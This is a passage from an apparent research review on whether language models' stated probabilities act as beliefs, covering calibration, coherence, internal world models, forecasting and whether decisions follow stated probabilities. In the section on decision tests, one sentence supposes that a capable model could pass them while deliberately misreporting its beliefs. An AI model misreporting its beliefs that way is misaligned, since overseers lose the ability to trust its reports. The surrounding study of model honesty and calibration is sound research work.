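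The view that probabilities describe a way of responding fits the post-trained models best. Their confidence changed with the training objective, and rewarding calibration improved their calibration where rewarding correctness had not. But simple corrections also worked, which counts against the strongest form of this view. Adjusting the temperature or comparing with a base model recovered calibrated confidence, which would have been impossible if the probabilities carried no information about which answers were right.

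## Whether calibrated prediction shows a model of the world

Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated and can't tell one day from another. Splitting the Brier score into parts makes the difference visible. Group $N$ days by forecast, so that the forecast was $f_k$ on $n_k$ of them and it rained on a share $o_k$ of those. If $\bar{o}$ is the overall share of rainy days, then

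$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (f_k - o_k)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (o_k - \bar{o})^2 \;+\; \bar{o}(1-\bar{o}).$$

The first term measures miscalibration. The second, called resolution, measures how well the forecaster separates rainy days from dry ones. The last term depends only on the climate and is 0.21 here. In the table, the second and third forecasters pick out the same quarter of days. It rains on 90% of those days and 10% of the others.

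| Forecasts | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 90% or 10% | 0 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 100% or 0% | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The overconfident forecaster is far more useful than the calibrated one who always says 30%. The semantic calibration that Nakkiran and colleagues found in base models concerns only the first term.

High resolution isn't strong evidence of understanding either, since someone who copies the television forecast has it too. Better evidence would be that a model's probabilities for related events are consistent with each other, that its internal states track the process that produces its data, or that it can forecast events nobody has reported yet.

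### Coherence between related answers

Probabilities are coherent if they obey the axioms of probability, so that the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. Incoherence makes predictions less accurate. Someone who gives 60% both to a price rising and to it not rising has squared errors of 0.16 and 0.36, a total of 0.52, whatever the price does. Giving 50% to each would reduce the total to 0.50.

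Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events, half of them about English weather and half about politics. The models judged each event and each combination separately. The researchers then added the answers up in ways that must give zero, such as

$$P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) - P(A \text{ or } B) = 0.$$

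Sums with equal numbers of positive and negative terms were close to zero, but sums with extra positive terms deviated from zero, and the deviation grew with the number of extra terms. People show the same pattern. Larger models deviated less, but none was fully coherent.

A pull toward 50% would explain this. Suppose that a judge has a coherent underlying probability $\theta$, draws $N$ imaginary samples from it and combines them with a prior of strength $\beta$. The average judgement is then

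$$\frac{N\theta + \beta}{N + 2\beta}.$$

With $N = 10$ and $\beta = 1$, underlying probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 become 0.33, 0.25 and 0.50, and the sum above comes to 0.08. Zhu and Griffiths favour this account but concede that a rival one, in which random noise corrupts the samples, fits their data as well. The pattern also doesn't prove that the underlying probabilities are coherent, because a system that answered 50% to every question would show it in its most extreme form.

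In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) used questions about dice to look for underlying probabilities in Gemma-2-9b's internal activations. On 480 test questions, the model's stated probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to a total that was off from 1 by 0.14 on average. For probabilities recovered from the activations, the total was off by 0.04. However, the recovery method builds in the rule that the two should add up to 1, and dividing each stated pair by its total cut the error to 0.002. The recovered probabilities also tracked the true ones no better than the stated probabilities did, with correlations of about 0.73 for both. The results are therefore weak evidence that the model has better probabilities internally than the ones it states.

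A model's probabilities also depend on how researchers obtain them. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that Qwen3.8-27B broke the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must sum to 1. It did so by 0.293 when the probability came from its first output token and by 0.122 when the model wrote a figure. This favours the view that the probabilities describe a way of responding, because two different probabilities for the same event can't both be the model's degree of belief.

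#### Current models and the law of total probability

Coherence is harder when the answer depends on something that the model has to infer. Suppose that a claim comes from a source that may be careful or careless. Writing $z$ for the kind of source, the law of total probability requires

$$P(X) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(X \mid z).$$

Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 80% if its source is careful and 20% if its source is careless. If the model assigns equal probability to the two kinds of source, it should give the claim 50% when asked directly.

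In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven current models such questions, using a separate prompt for each probability. The prompts included records for inferring $z$, such as a source's past accuracy or an inspection log. Potash used log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, to measure the gap between the direct answer and the sum. In the example, a direct answer of 60% would give a gap of 0.41. Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, which separated gaps that depended on the wording from gaps that persisted.

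| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Variation with wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

The two most coherent models were less than two percentage points from coherence on average. The persistent gap was statistically distinguishable from zero for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. The persistent gap can exceed the average gap because it is calculated from a subset of the questions and gives large gaps more weight. GLM and Gemini have the same average gap. Averaging several answers would reduce GLM's gap, because its answers mostly scatter around coherence, but Gemini's answers would stay incoherent.

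All seven models were almost perfectly coherent on the artificial problems that stated every number, where coherence requires only correct arithmetic. The gaps were largest when the evidence was verbal and the claim was a conjunction of linked parts, reaching 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern for accuracy. The best reasoning models made no serious errors of belief on the simplest inference problems but did on problems with more features.

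Within every model, questions with larger gaps also had larger errors against the true probability, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Some link is inevitable, because when two figures that should be equal differ, at least one is wrong. The link is still useful because anyone can compute the gap without knowing the answer.

These results weaken the claim that a post-trained model's stated probabilities can never work like beliefs. But Potash's problems supply the evidence in the prompt, so they test whether a model can reason from the records it is given and show little about what else it has learned about the world.

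### Tracking a hidden process

Whether a model's answers are coherent with one another is a separate question from whether its internal state tracks what the data describe. Researchers mostly study this tracking in small models trained for the purpose, because they then know the process that generated every sequence.

The best-known case is Othello-GPT. Li and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network used for current language models, to predict the next move in records of the board game Othello. The training data contained only lists of moves, with no board positions, but a probe, a simple predictor trained on a network's internal activations, could recover the position of the pieces.

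In Othello, the moves so far determine the board. Often they leave the state of the world uncertain, and a good predictor then needs a probability for each possible state. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, call this distribution a belief state. One of their examples is a sequence that repeats three steps: a 0, a 1 and a random digit. An observer who joins partway through doesn't know which step comes next. If the row $\eta$ holds the observer's probabilities for the three steps, seeing the digit $x$ changes it to

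$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}.$$

The entry of $T^{(x)}$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the chance that step $i$ produces $x$ and leads to step $j$. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a sequence keeps repeating a fixed 0, a fixed 1, and a random digit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. An observer who knows this pattern and has just seen "01" knows that the random digit comes next. An observer who has just seen "10" knows that the next digit is either the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, with equal chances. Both should give the next digit a 50% chance of being 0, but their predictions for the digit after that should differ. It is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a 75% chance of being 1 in the second. A model that kept only its next-token prediction would lose this difference and predict worse one step later. Training on next-token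 prediction therefore favors models that represent more than the next token.

Shai and colleagues tested this on small transformers trained on two harder processes. For one of them, the exact belief states form a fractal when plotted inside a triangle. A linear map from the network's final activations reproduced the fractal, even for inputs not used to fit the map. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the pattern collapsed to a point, so the fit was not an artefact of having many activations to choose from.

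The other process has 36 belief states, many of which share the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the network's internal representations closely matched distances between the belief states ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect fit) and matched differences in next-token probabilities much less closely ($R^2 = 0.31$). The information about belief states was spread over several layers and could not be recovered from the final layer alone.

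The processes had only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. Shai and colleagues showed that the network contains the belief states, but not that it uses them to make predictions. For natural language, an exact belief state would have more dimensions than the network, so the network would have to compress it.

The result is compatible with the view that models are accurate about text but not about truth. The hidden process that produces web text includes the writer as well as the world. Shai and colleagues describe different users as hidden components of the data that a model has to identify. An ideal belief state would cover what the writer knows and tends to report. Deriving what Wagner and Abend call the event distribution from that state would require further inference about how reports relate to events.

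### How good predictions can come with a wrong map

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of Connect Four in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. Any column with space is a legal move. A predictor that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 has no information about the board, but with 1,000 rows its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions. If the players choose at random, it is also perfectly calibrated until the first column fills up.

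A model can predict legal next moves well without tracking the board, because very different positions can allow the same next moves. Two positions may differ only in what is legal hundreds of moves later. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model would have recovered the rules completely if its set of legal next tokens were exactly right after every possible sequence. But a model that is right 99% of the time may have recovered none of them.

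They therefore tested longer continuations. They trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave the start, the destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "southwest". One set of routes used the shortest paths, another used shortest paths after random changes to the street lengths, and a third consisted of random walks. For the test of sameness, they took two routes that reached the same intersection with the same destination and checked whether the model accepted the same continuations after both. For the test of difference, they checked whether it recognised continuations that are legal from one place but not from another.

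| Training routes | Next turn legal | Location recovered by a probe | Sameness | Difference (recall) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Altered shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The first two columns of scores look excellent, and the shortest-path model also found the true shortest route in 97% of new cases. But it could not reliably recover from detours. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of its turns with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%. When they replaced 10%, the share fell to 6%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 51% of the time when they replaced 75% of its turns.

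The two Othello models, one trained on artificial games and the other on championship games, differed in the same way. Both had passed the earlier tests, but only the model trained on artificial games did well on the new ones. It kept producing nearly perfect games after forced detours, while the other failed immediately. Expert play and shortest paths cover few of the situations that the rules allow, so a model can predict them well without learning the rest.

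In 2025, Vafa, Chang and colleagues extended the argument to physics. Their transformer predicted planetary orbits well, but when they adapted it to related tasks, it did not apply Newton's mechanics.

General language models have failed such tests too. Vafa and colleagues gave eight of them puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often accepted different further clues after each set, so it scored only 0.21 on sameness. A Qwen model scored highest, at 0.53. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the result may not hold for reasoning models.

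#### A correct map that the model sometimes misreads

Vafa and colleagues also drew a map from the random-walk model's routes. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over others, and they concluded that the model was far from having learned Manhattan's street layout. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internals of the same model and reached a different conclusion.

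Researchers found a distinct internal direction for each intersection and could use these directions to read the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. To test whether the model used these directions, they replaced the one for the current intersection with the one for an intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the model then chose the turn that would have been right from the other intersection. It never chose that turn without the edit, and chose it in 8% of cases when the replacement was for a random intersection. A probe also correctly identified the intersection a street led to for 89.2% of legal moves from intersections left out of the probe's training.

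The errors came from the model losing track of its position. It represents thousands of intersections as directions in a space of a few hundred dimensions, so the directions overlap. When the signal for the true intersection is weak, the signal for a wrong one can be stronger, and the model makes a turn that would be legal at the wrong intersection. Many of these mix-ups still produce a legal turn, because intersections with the same legal turns have similar directions. Illegal turns were common when the model had made 60 or more moves and was still far from the destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test.

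Strengthening the signal for the correct position raised the share of test routes without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%. The repair was incomplete, since the sameness score rose only from 0.52 to 0.69. The defence also doesn't extend to the models trained on shortest paths. In those models, Beckmann and colleagues used the same method and could read the position reliably at only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections. Vafa and colleagues report much higher figures, 91% and 92%, but they scored their probe on routes, in which busy intersections presumably count for more.

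This case separates two of the competing explanations unusually well. Only 6% of the illegal turns were unlucky draws of very improbable tokens, whereas most would have been if sampling were the main problem. In the rest, the model gave illegal turns noticeable probability, which fits the view that training leaves the distribution wrong where data are scarce and errors hardly affect the loss.

### Forecasting events that nobody has reported

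Forecasting real events tests a model's knowledge of a world less orderly than street maps and board games, which have fixed rules. If an event happens after the training text was collected, its outcome can't be in that text.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, write that language models generally forecast worse than people until 2024, when several papers reported systems that rivalled the human forecasts on sites such as Metaculus. They tested models from that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, on 242 questions from forecasting sites and 1,000 generated from news articles. They asked whether the coherence of a model's forecasts, which anyone can check before the outcomes are known, predicts their accuracy.

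It did for some rules. One check was whether the forecasts obeyed

$$P(A)\,P(B \mid A) = P(A \text{ and } B).$$

Across forecasters, violations of this rule correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions from the news. For the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1, the correlations were 0.60 on the forecasting-site questions and −0.36 on the news questions. Part of the link exists because better models are often better at everything. Even o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models at the time, broke the rule for opposites on more than half of the questions by at least as much as a forecaster who gives an event 50% and its opposite 60%.

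Paleka and colleagues then adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to obey particular rules. The forecasts became more coherent on those rules, but neither their accuracy nor their coherence on other rules reliably improved. Giving 50% to every question would satisfy several of the rules at once, so checking coherence is more useful for detecting problems in forecasts than as a goal.

#### What a forecasting score measures

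A forecasting system's score depends on more than the model's own knowledge, including how recent its information is. Paleka and colleagues point out that a stronger model can score worse than a weaker one just because its training data end earlier. A system that searches the web has newer information, but if it finds the odds on a prediction market, its score partly measures the market's accuracy.

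Averaging also helps, for a purely mathematical reason. For forecasts $f_1, \dots, f_m$ with mean $\bar{f}$ and an outcome $z$ of 0 or 1,

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_i (f_i - z)^2 = (\bar{f} - z)^2 + \frac{1}{m}\sum_i (f_i - \bar{f})^2.$$

If three forecasts give an event probabilities of 50%, 70% and 90%, and the event happens, their average squared error is 0.117, while the squared error of their mean, 70%, is 0.090. Averaging reduces the error by the variance of the forecasts, without any further knowledge. A fair comparison would therefore set a single model forecast against a single person's, or an average of models against a crowd, with the same cut-off date for information. It would also report calibration and resolution separately, since an overcautious model might have better calibration than a bold human forecaster but worse resolution.

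The 2024 results can't show how the models of 2026 compare with human forecasters, or how much of their accuracy depends on search, averaging and prompting. These questions matter most for the view that models are accurate only about text. A model could do somewhat better than most of the people who wrote its training text by combining their views. A model that regularly beat well-informed crowds without search or access to their odds would be much harder to explain this way.

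## Whether models' decisions follow their probabilities

A model that forecasts well may still make choices that don't fit its forecasts. Decision theory provides a standard for checking this. Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to test a patient for a disease, and missing a case costs twice as much as testing a healthy person. If the patient is ill with probability $p$, skipping the test costs $2p$ on average and testing costs $1-p$. Testing is the better choice when

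$$2p > 1-p, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

If a missed case is $r$ times as bad as a false alarm, it is best to flag a patient when the probability of illness exceeds $1/(r+1)$. A bet that wins $r$ points if the patient is ill and loses one point otherwise is worth taking above the same threshold. Minimum Bayes risk decoding likewise chooses the text with the lowest expected loss.

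### Beliefs and habits

A model could also choose well by habit. The rule "test everyone over 60 with high blood pressure" uses no probability, but it would often lead to the same decision as the threshold. Researchers can distinguish the two by keeping the patient the same and changing how bad a missed case is compared with an unnecessary test, which moves the threshold. A model that acts on a probability of 25% should test at a threshold of 20% but not at 33%, while a model with a fixed habit would make the same decision at both. A looser habit, such as testing more people whenever the prompt stresses missed cases, could also change the decision, but there is no reason to expect the change to happen at the right threshold or to match the probabilities the model gives elsewhere.

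Some of these experiments use inferred probabilities, in addition to probabilities that the model states or that researchers obtain by sampling its outputs. Researchers infer a probability by calculating the number that best explains a set of the model's responses.

How often a model chooses an action is not its degree of belief. A model that put the chance of illness at 40% and tested whenever that chance exceeded one third would test the patient in 100% of samples.

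### One inferred probability for sixteen responses

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked whether a single inferred probability per case could predict how a model responds to many different prompts about it. They tested nine models, from Google's small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three areas:

- **Kidney disease.** The model reads the profile of a patient from a US health survey and decides whether to screen for chronic kidney disease.
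- **Werewolf.** The model reads the transcript of a game in which some players are secretly werewolves, and decides whether to vote against a particular player.
- **Social science.** The model reads about two versions of a survey experiment and makes decisions that depend on which one produced the higher average outcome.

Smolin and Wilder gave the model 16 separate prompts for each case. They asked for a numerical probability in one, a choice among five levels of likelihood in two, and a decision in the other 13. Twelve of the decision prompts used a threshold of 33.3%, 20%, 10% or 5%. The researchers expressed each threshold in three equivalent ways: as a minimum probability, as how much worse one type of error was than the other, and as a bet.

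If $z$ is the inferred probability for a case, the chance $q_j$ that the model takes action $j$ follows

$$\log\frac{q_j}{1-q_j} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta_j > 0.$$

Because $\beta_j$ is positive, a higher $z$ always makes the action more likely. A large $\beta_j$ makes the model switch sharply at its threshold. With a threshold of one third, raising $z$ from 25% to 50% raises the chance of acting from 40% to 67% if $\beta_j = 1$, and from 16% to 94% if $\beta_j = 4$. To put $z$ on the scale of ordinary probabilities, Smolin and Wilder assume that the model's stated figure equals $z$ on average.

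They fitted the formula to some cases and tested it on others. For each new case, they inferred $z$ from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred $z$ from the decisions and used it to predict the answers. For the strongest models, the predictions ordered 80–95% of pairs of responses correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 60–90% of the variance. The predictions were much less accurate for weak models. These models were still more likely to act when $z$ was higher, but the relationship was loose.

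A stricter test fitted the formula without one way of expressing the threshold, one of the three areas, or both. This time, the thresholds came directly from the prompts. Predictions for the strongest models remained accurate, with an AUROC close to 1 and about 60–80% of the variance explained. So a formula fitted to decisions about kidney patients and survey experiments could predict decisions about werewolves. This is good evidence against a separate habit for each kind of prompt, because separate habits would not be expected to fit a shared formula. For weaker models, the predictions became much less accurate.

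For the best models, one stated probability gave over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of all the other responses combined. Weaker models' stated probabilities were less informative. These models also applied different thresholds to equivalent problems, and often needed a higher probability to accept a bet. Smolin and Wilder note that this could be risk aversion and need not be irrational.

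A single number predicts the models' responses, but the results don't show that it causes them. A patient's age, for example, could raise both the stated probability and the rate of screening without either affecting the other. The prompts also told the models to reason before answering, so a model may have written down an estimate and compared it with the threshold. Its decision would then depend on a probability, but the model might have formed that probability only while reasoning.

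Another experiment suggests that reasoning changes the estimate. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason five times about each of 30 cases per area, and sampled five stated probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation among the probabilities stated for the same case came from differences in the preceding reasoning. Decisions were also generally easier to predict from probabilities that followed the same reasoning as the decisions. A probability stated in one conversation is therefore an imperfect measure of what guides a decision in another.

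### Information that stated probabilities leave out

If a model's stated probability reflects all the information it uses to predict an outcome, knowing its decision shouldn't help us predict that outcome any better. Suppose a model states a 30% probability of a disease for each of 100 patients, 30 of whom have it. The model then diagnoses the disease in 40 patients, 24 of whom have it. That is 60% of the diagnosed patients, compared with 10% of the others. The model must have used information in its diagnoses that its stated probabilities didn't reflect.

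In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied this test to diagnoses of heart disease and diabetes, and to fever and crying in children. The models could diagnose a condition, rule it out or defer the decision. The models gave their probabilities and decisions in separate conversations, so a stated probability could not influence the decision.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed the test. To measure how badly they failed, Yamin and colleagues predicted each patient's condition from the stated probability alone, then from the probability and the decision together. Adding the decision cut the squared error by an average of 15.2% for Llama 4 Scout, but by about 5–6% for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 with minimal or high reasoning. Recalibrating the stated probabilities did not remove the problem.

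They also tested whether, as the stated probability of illness rises, choices shift toward actions that are worth more if the patient is ill. The shift was clear in nine of the 16 combinations, and the results contradicted it in only one, Llama on fever. Neither test requires knowing how a model weighs its errors.

Yamin and colleagues prove that if a model passes both tests, its observed behaviour matches that of some nearly rational decision-maker who believes the probabilities the model states. This does not prove that the model believes them, since a sufficiently capable model could pass while deliberately misreporting its beliefs. Success on these tests was also not reliably associated with obeying the axioms of probability.

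Smolin and Wilder ran a similar test on their inferred probabilities and found that the decisions of capable models added little information about the outcome beyond those probabilities. This is consistent with the failures of stated probabilities, because Smolin and Wilder inferred each probability from all 16 responses, including the decisions. Each inferred probability therefore already included much of the information in the decisions.

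### Whether models adopt the user's costs

A decision depends on the penalties assigned to bad outcomes as well as on probabilities, so a model with good probability estimates can still make choices its user would reject. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) used the same models and medical tasks to find the penalties that best explained each model's decisions, given its stated probabilities. They then told the models to use particular penalties and repeated the calculation.

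The inferred costs usually moved toward those in the prompt, but often by too little or too much, and sometimes they moved the wrong way. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to end up near the target. With minimal reasoning, it was the most likely to fall short. Llama overshot most often, and DeepSeek-R1 moved in the wrong direction most often.

The models also described their own costs poorly. The table shows the share of decisions that fit the costs a model reported for the task in general, and the share that fit the costs inferred from its decisions.

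| Model | Reported costs | Inferred costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% |

The inferred costs have an advantage over the reported ones because Yamin and colleagues fitted them to these decisions. Even so, the reported costs match between a quarter and just over half of a model's decisions, so they explain its decisions poorly.

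Giving the models a better probability changed how they weighed the options, as well as how likely they took the illness to be. If only the probability had changed, the new figure and the penalties inferred from a model's earlier decisions should have predicted how much its decisions improved. The correlation between predicted and actual improvements was −0.26. It rose to 0.75 when Yamin and colleagues let the inferred penalties change too. With a probability in the prompt, the models acted as if deferring carried a larger penalty than before.

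### Choosing which tasks to attempt

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their own chance of solving each of 1,140 Python problems before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most predicted better than chance which problems they would solve. Newer and larger models were not generally better at this, though Claude models improved from one version to the next.

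The researchers then offered each model a series of nine programming contracts. A correct solution earned \$1 and a failure cost \$1. The model could solve about half of the tasks, so accepting everything would earn about nothing on average. To maximize expected profit, a model should accept whenever its chance of success is above 50%. If losing a dollar matters twice as much as gaining one, the threshold is two thirds.

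For each level of earlier profit, Barkan and colleagues looked for the stated probability that best separated the contracts a model accepted from those it rejected. Nearly all the decisions fit these thresholds, and every model appeared averse to risk. The decisions were therefore roughly rational given the stated probabilities. But those probabilities were too high, so the models accepted contracts they should have declined.

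Some models became more cautious after failing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. Its stated chances of success fell much less than its acceptance rate. It got no better at telling which tasks it could solve, so it earned more mainly by being more cautious. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, and its profits stayed near zero.

Working on a task did not reliably make models less overconfident either. In longer software repairs, Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

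The contract experiment is a weak test of whether the model's belief guides its decision. The model wrote its estimated chance of success just before its decision, in the same reply, so it could have made the decision fit the estimate. The researchers also chose the thresholds after seeing the decisions. The prompt told the model to decline any contract it was not confident about, which could explain why the model appeared averse to risk.

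*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) provides contrary evidence from a test of whether models bet in the direction of their stated beliefs. According to Sun and colleagues, the test showed that well-calibrated confidence does not necessarily lead to consistent actions. Caution could explain why a model refuses a favourable bet, but not why it would bet against its stated belief. Barkan and colleagues' models acted consistently despite being badly calibrated, so neither property guarantees the other.

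### Separating poor beliefs from poor use of them

Sun and colleagues measure the two kinds of error separately. Let $L(a, p)$ be the expected cost of action $a$ when the probability is $p$. If $p^*$ is the true probability, $a^*$ the best action under it, $\hat{a}$ the model's action and $a_{\text{stated}}$ the best action under its stated probability, then

$$\underbrace{L(\hat{a}, p^*) - L(a^*, p^*)}_{\text{total loss}} = \underbrace{L(a_{\text{stated}}, p^*) - L(a^*, p^*)}_{\text{loss from belief}} + \underbrace{L(\hat{a}, p^*) - L(a_{\text{stated}}, p^*)}_{\text{loss from use}}.$$

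Suppose that a patient's true chance of illness is 40% and that missing a case is again twice as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, the average loss is 0.6 with testing and 0.8 without it.

| Stated probability | Decision | Loss from belief | Loss from use | Total loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | No test | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 45% | No test | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 30% | Test | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

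In the last row, the decision is better than the stated probability would justify, so it may have rested on a different estimate.

Sun and colleagues gave models a table of past observations and asked for the probability that a new case was positive. In separate conversations, they asked for decisions under nine sets of losses. These are some of the results for the hardest problems, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible loss.

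| Model | Loss from belief | Loss from use | Total loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning | 0.017 | 0.005 | 0.021 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 0.015 | 0.019 | 0.034 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high reasoning | 0.026 | −0.010 | 0.016 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, no reasoning | 0.031 | 0.061 | 0.093 |

Reasoning helped GPT-5.5 act on its probabilities but did not make them more accurate. Part of the loss from belief depends on what counts as the true probability. The observations also supported another reasonable estimate of that probability, and the average total loss was 25% lower when measured against it.

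A loss from use can occur because a model applies the costs badly or because it doesn't base its decision on the probability it stated. To distinguish these causes, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the probability and asked only for the action. With reasoning, it reliably chose the right action, so its remaining losses from use probably occurred because its decisions didn't match its stated probabilities. Without reasoning, it chose the right action only 87–90% of the time, so some of its errors came from applying the costs badly.

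#### Training decisions without training beliefs

Training experiments provide the clearest evidence that a model can improve its decisions without improving its stated probabilities. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to estimate and act on the risk of hail from weather reports and the risk of infection from clinical notes. The table shows how each kind of training changed the losses when the model gave its probability and decision in separate conversations. Negative numbers are improvements.

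| What training rewarded | Hail: belief | Hail: total | Infection: belief | Infection: total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate probabilities | −0.125 | −0.024 | −0.079 | −0.025 |
| Good decisions | −0.020 | −0.184 | −0.035 | −0.180 |
| Each on half the examples | −0.136 | −0.159 | −0.069 | −0.153 |

Rewarding good decisions greatly improved the model's decisions but hardly improved its stated probabilities, while rewarding accurate probabilities did the reverse. Sun and colleagues suggest that training on decisions may teach the model a shortcut that skips forming a belief. When the model had to state a probability before deciding, the benefit of this training on the hail task fell from 0.184 to 0.032. But the benefit fell partly because asking for a probability first had already improved the untrained model's decisions, which left less to gain.

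If the model did learn a shortcut, it was probably more than a fixed rule about which cases usually call for action. In a task with artificial data, training on four of the nine thresholds also improved decisions at the other five. In the clinical task, the improvement carried over to decisions with an added option to defer. The model may have improved an internal estimate that its stated probabilities don't reflect.

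### What would show that a belief causes the action

All of these studies rely on prompts and outputs, so they can't show whether an internal estimate causes a decision. They also don't compare a model's decisions with how often it gives each answer when sampled repeatedly, which is the measure on which base models are well calibrated.

A direct test would change the internal state that represents the probability without changing the prompt. Beckmann and colleagues ran this kind of test by editing the taxi model's internal signal for its position.

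Suppose a researcher raises a model's internal estimate for a patient from 30% to 40%. If the estimate guides decisions, the model should switch from not testing to testing when the threshold for testing is one third. It should still test when the threshold is 20% and still decline when it is 50%. An edit that only made the model more inclined to answer "yes" would not be expected to produce this pattern. The switch should also occur at the same threshold when the prompt describes a bet, and a random edit of the same size should not produce it.

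The model's stated probability should also rise to about 40%. If the decisions changed but the stated probability did not, that probability would not reflect the estimate behind the decisions.

Changing a probability in the model's written reasoning would be easier, and would show whether the model uses what it writes. But Yamin and colleagues found that adding a probability to a prompt also changes how models weigh costs. A fair test would therefore compare two versions of the reasoning that both include a probability and differ only in its value, such as 30% and 40%.
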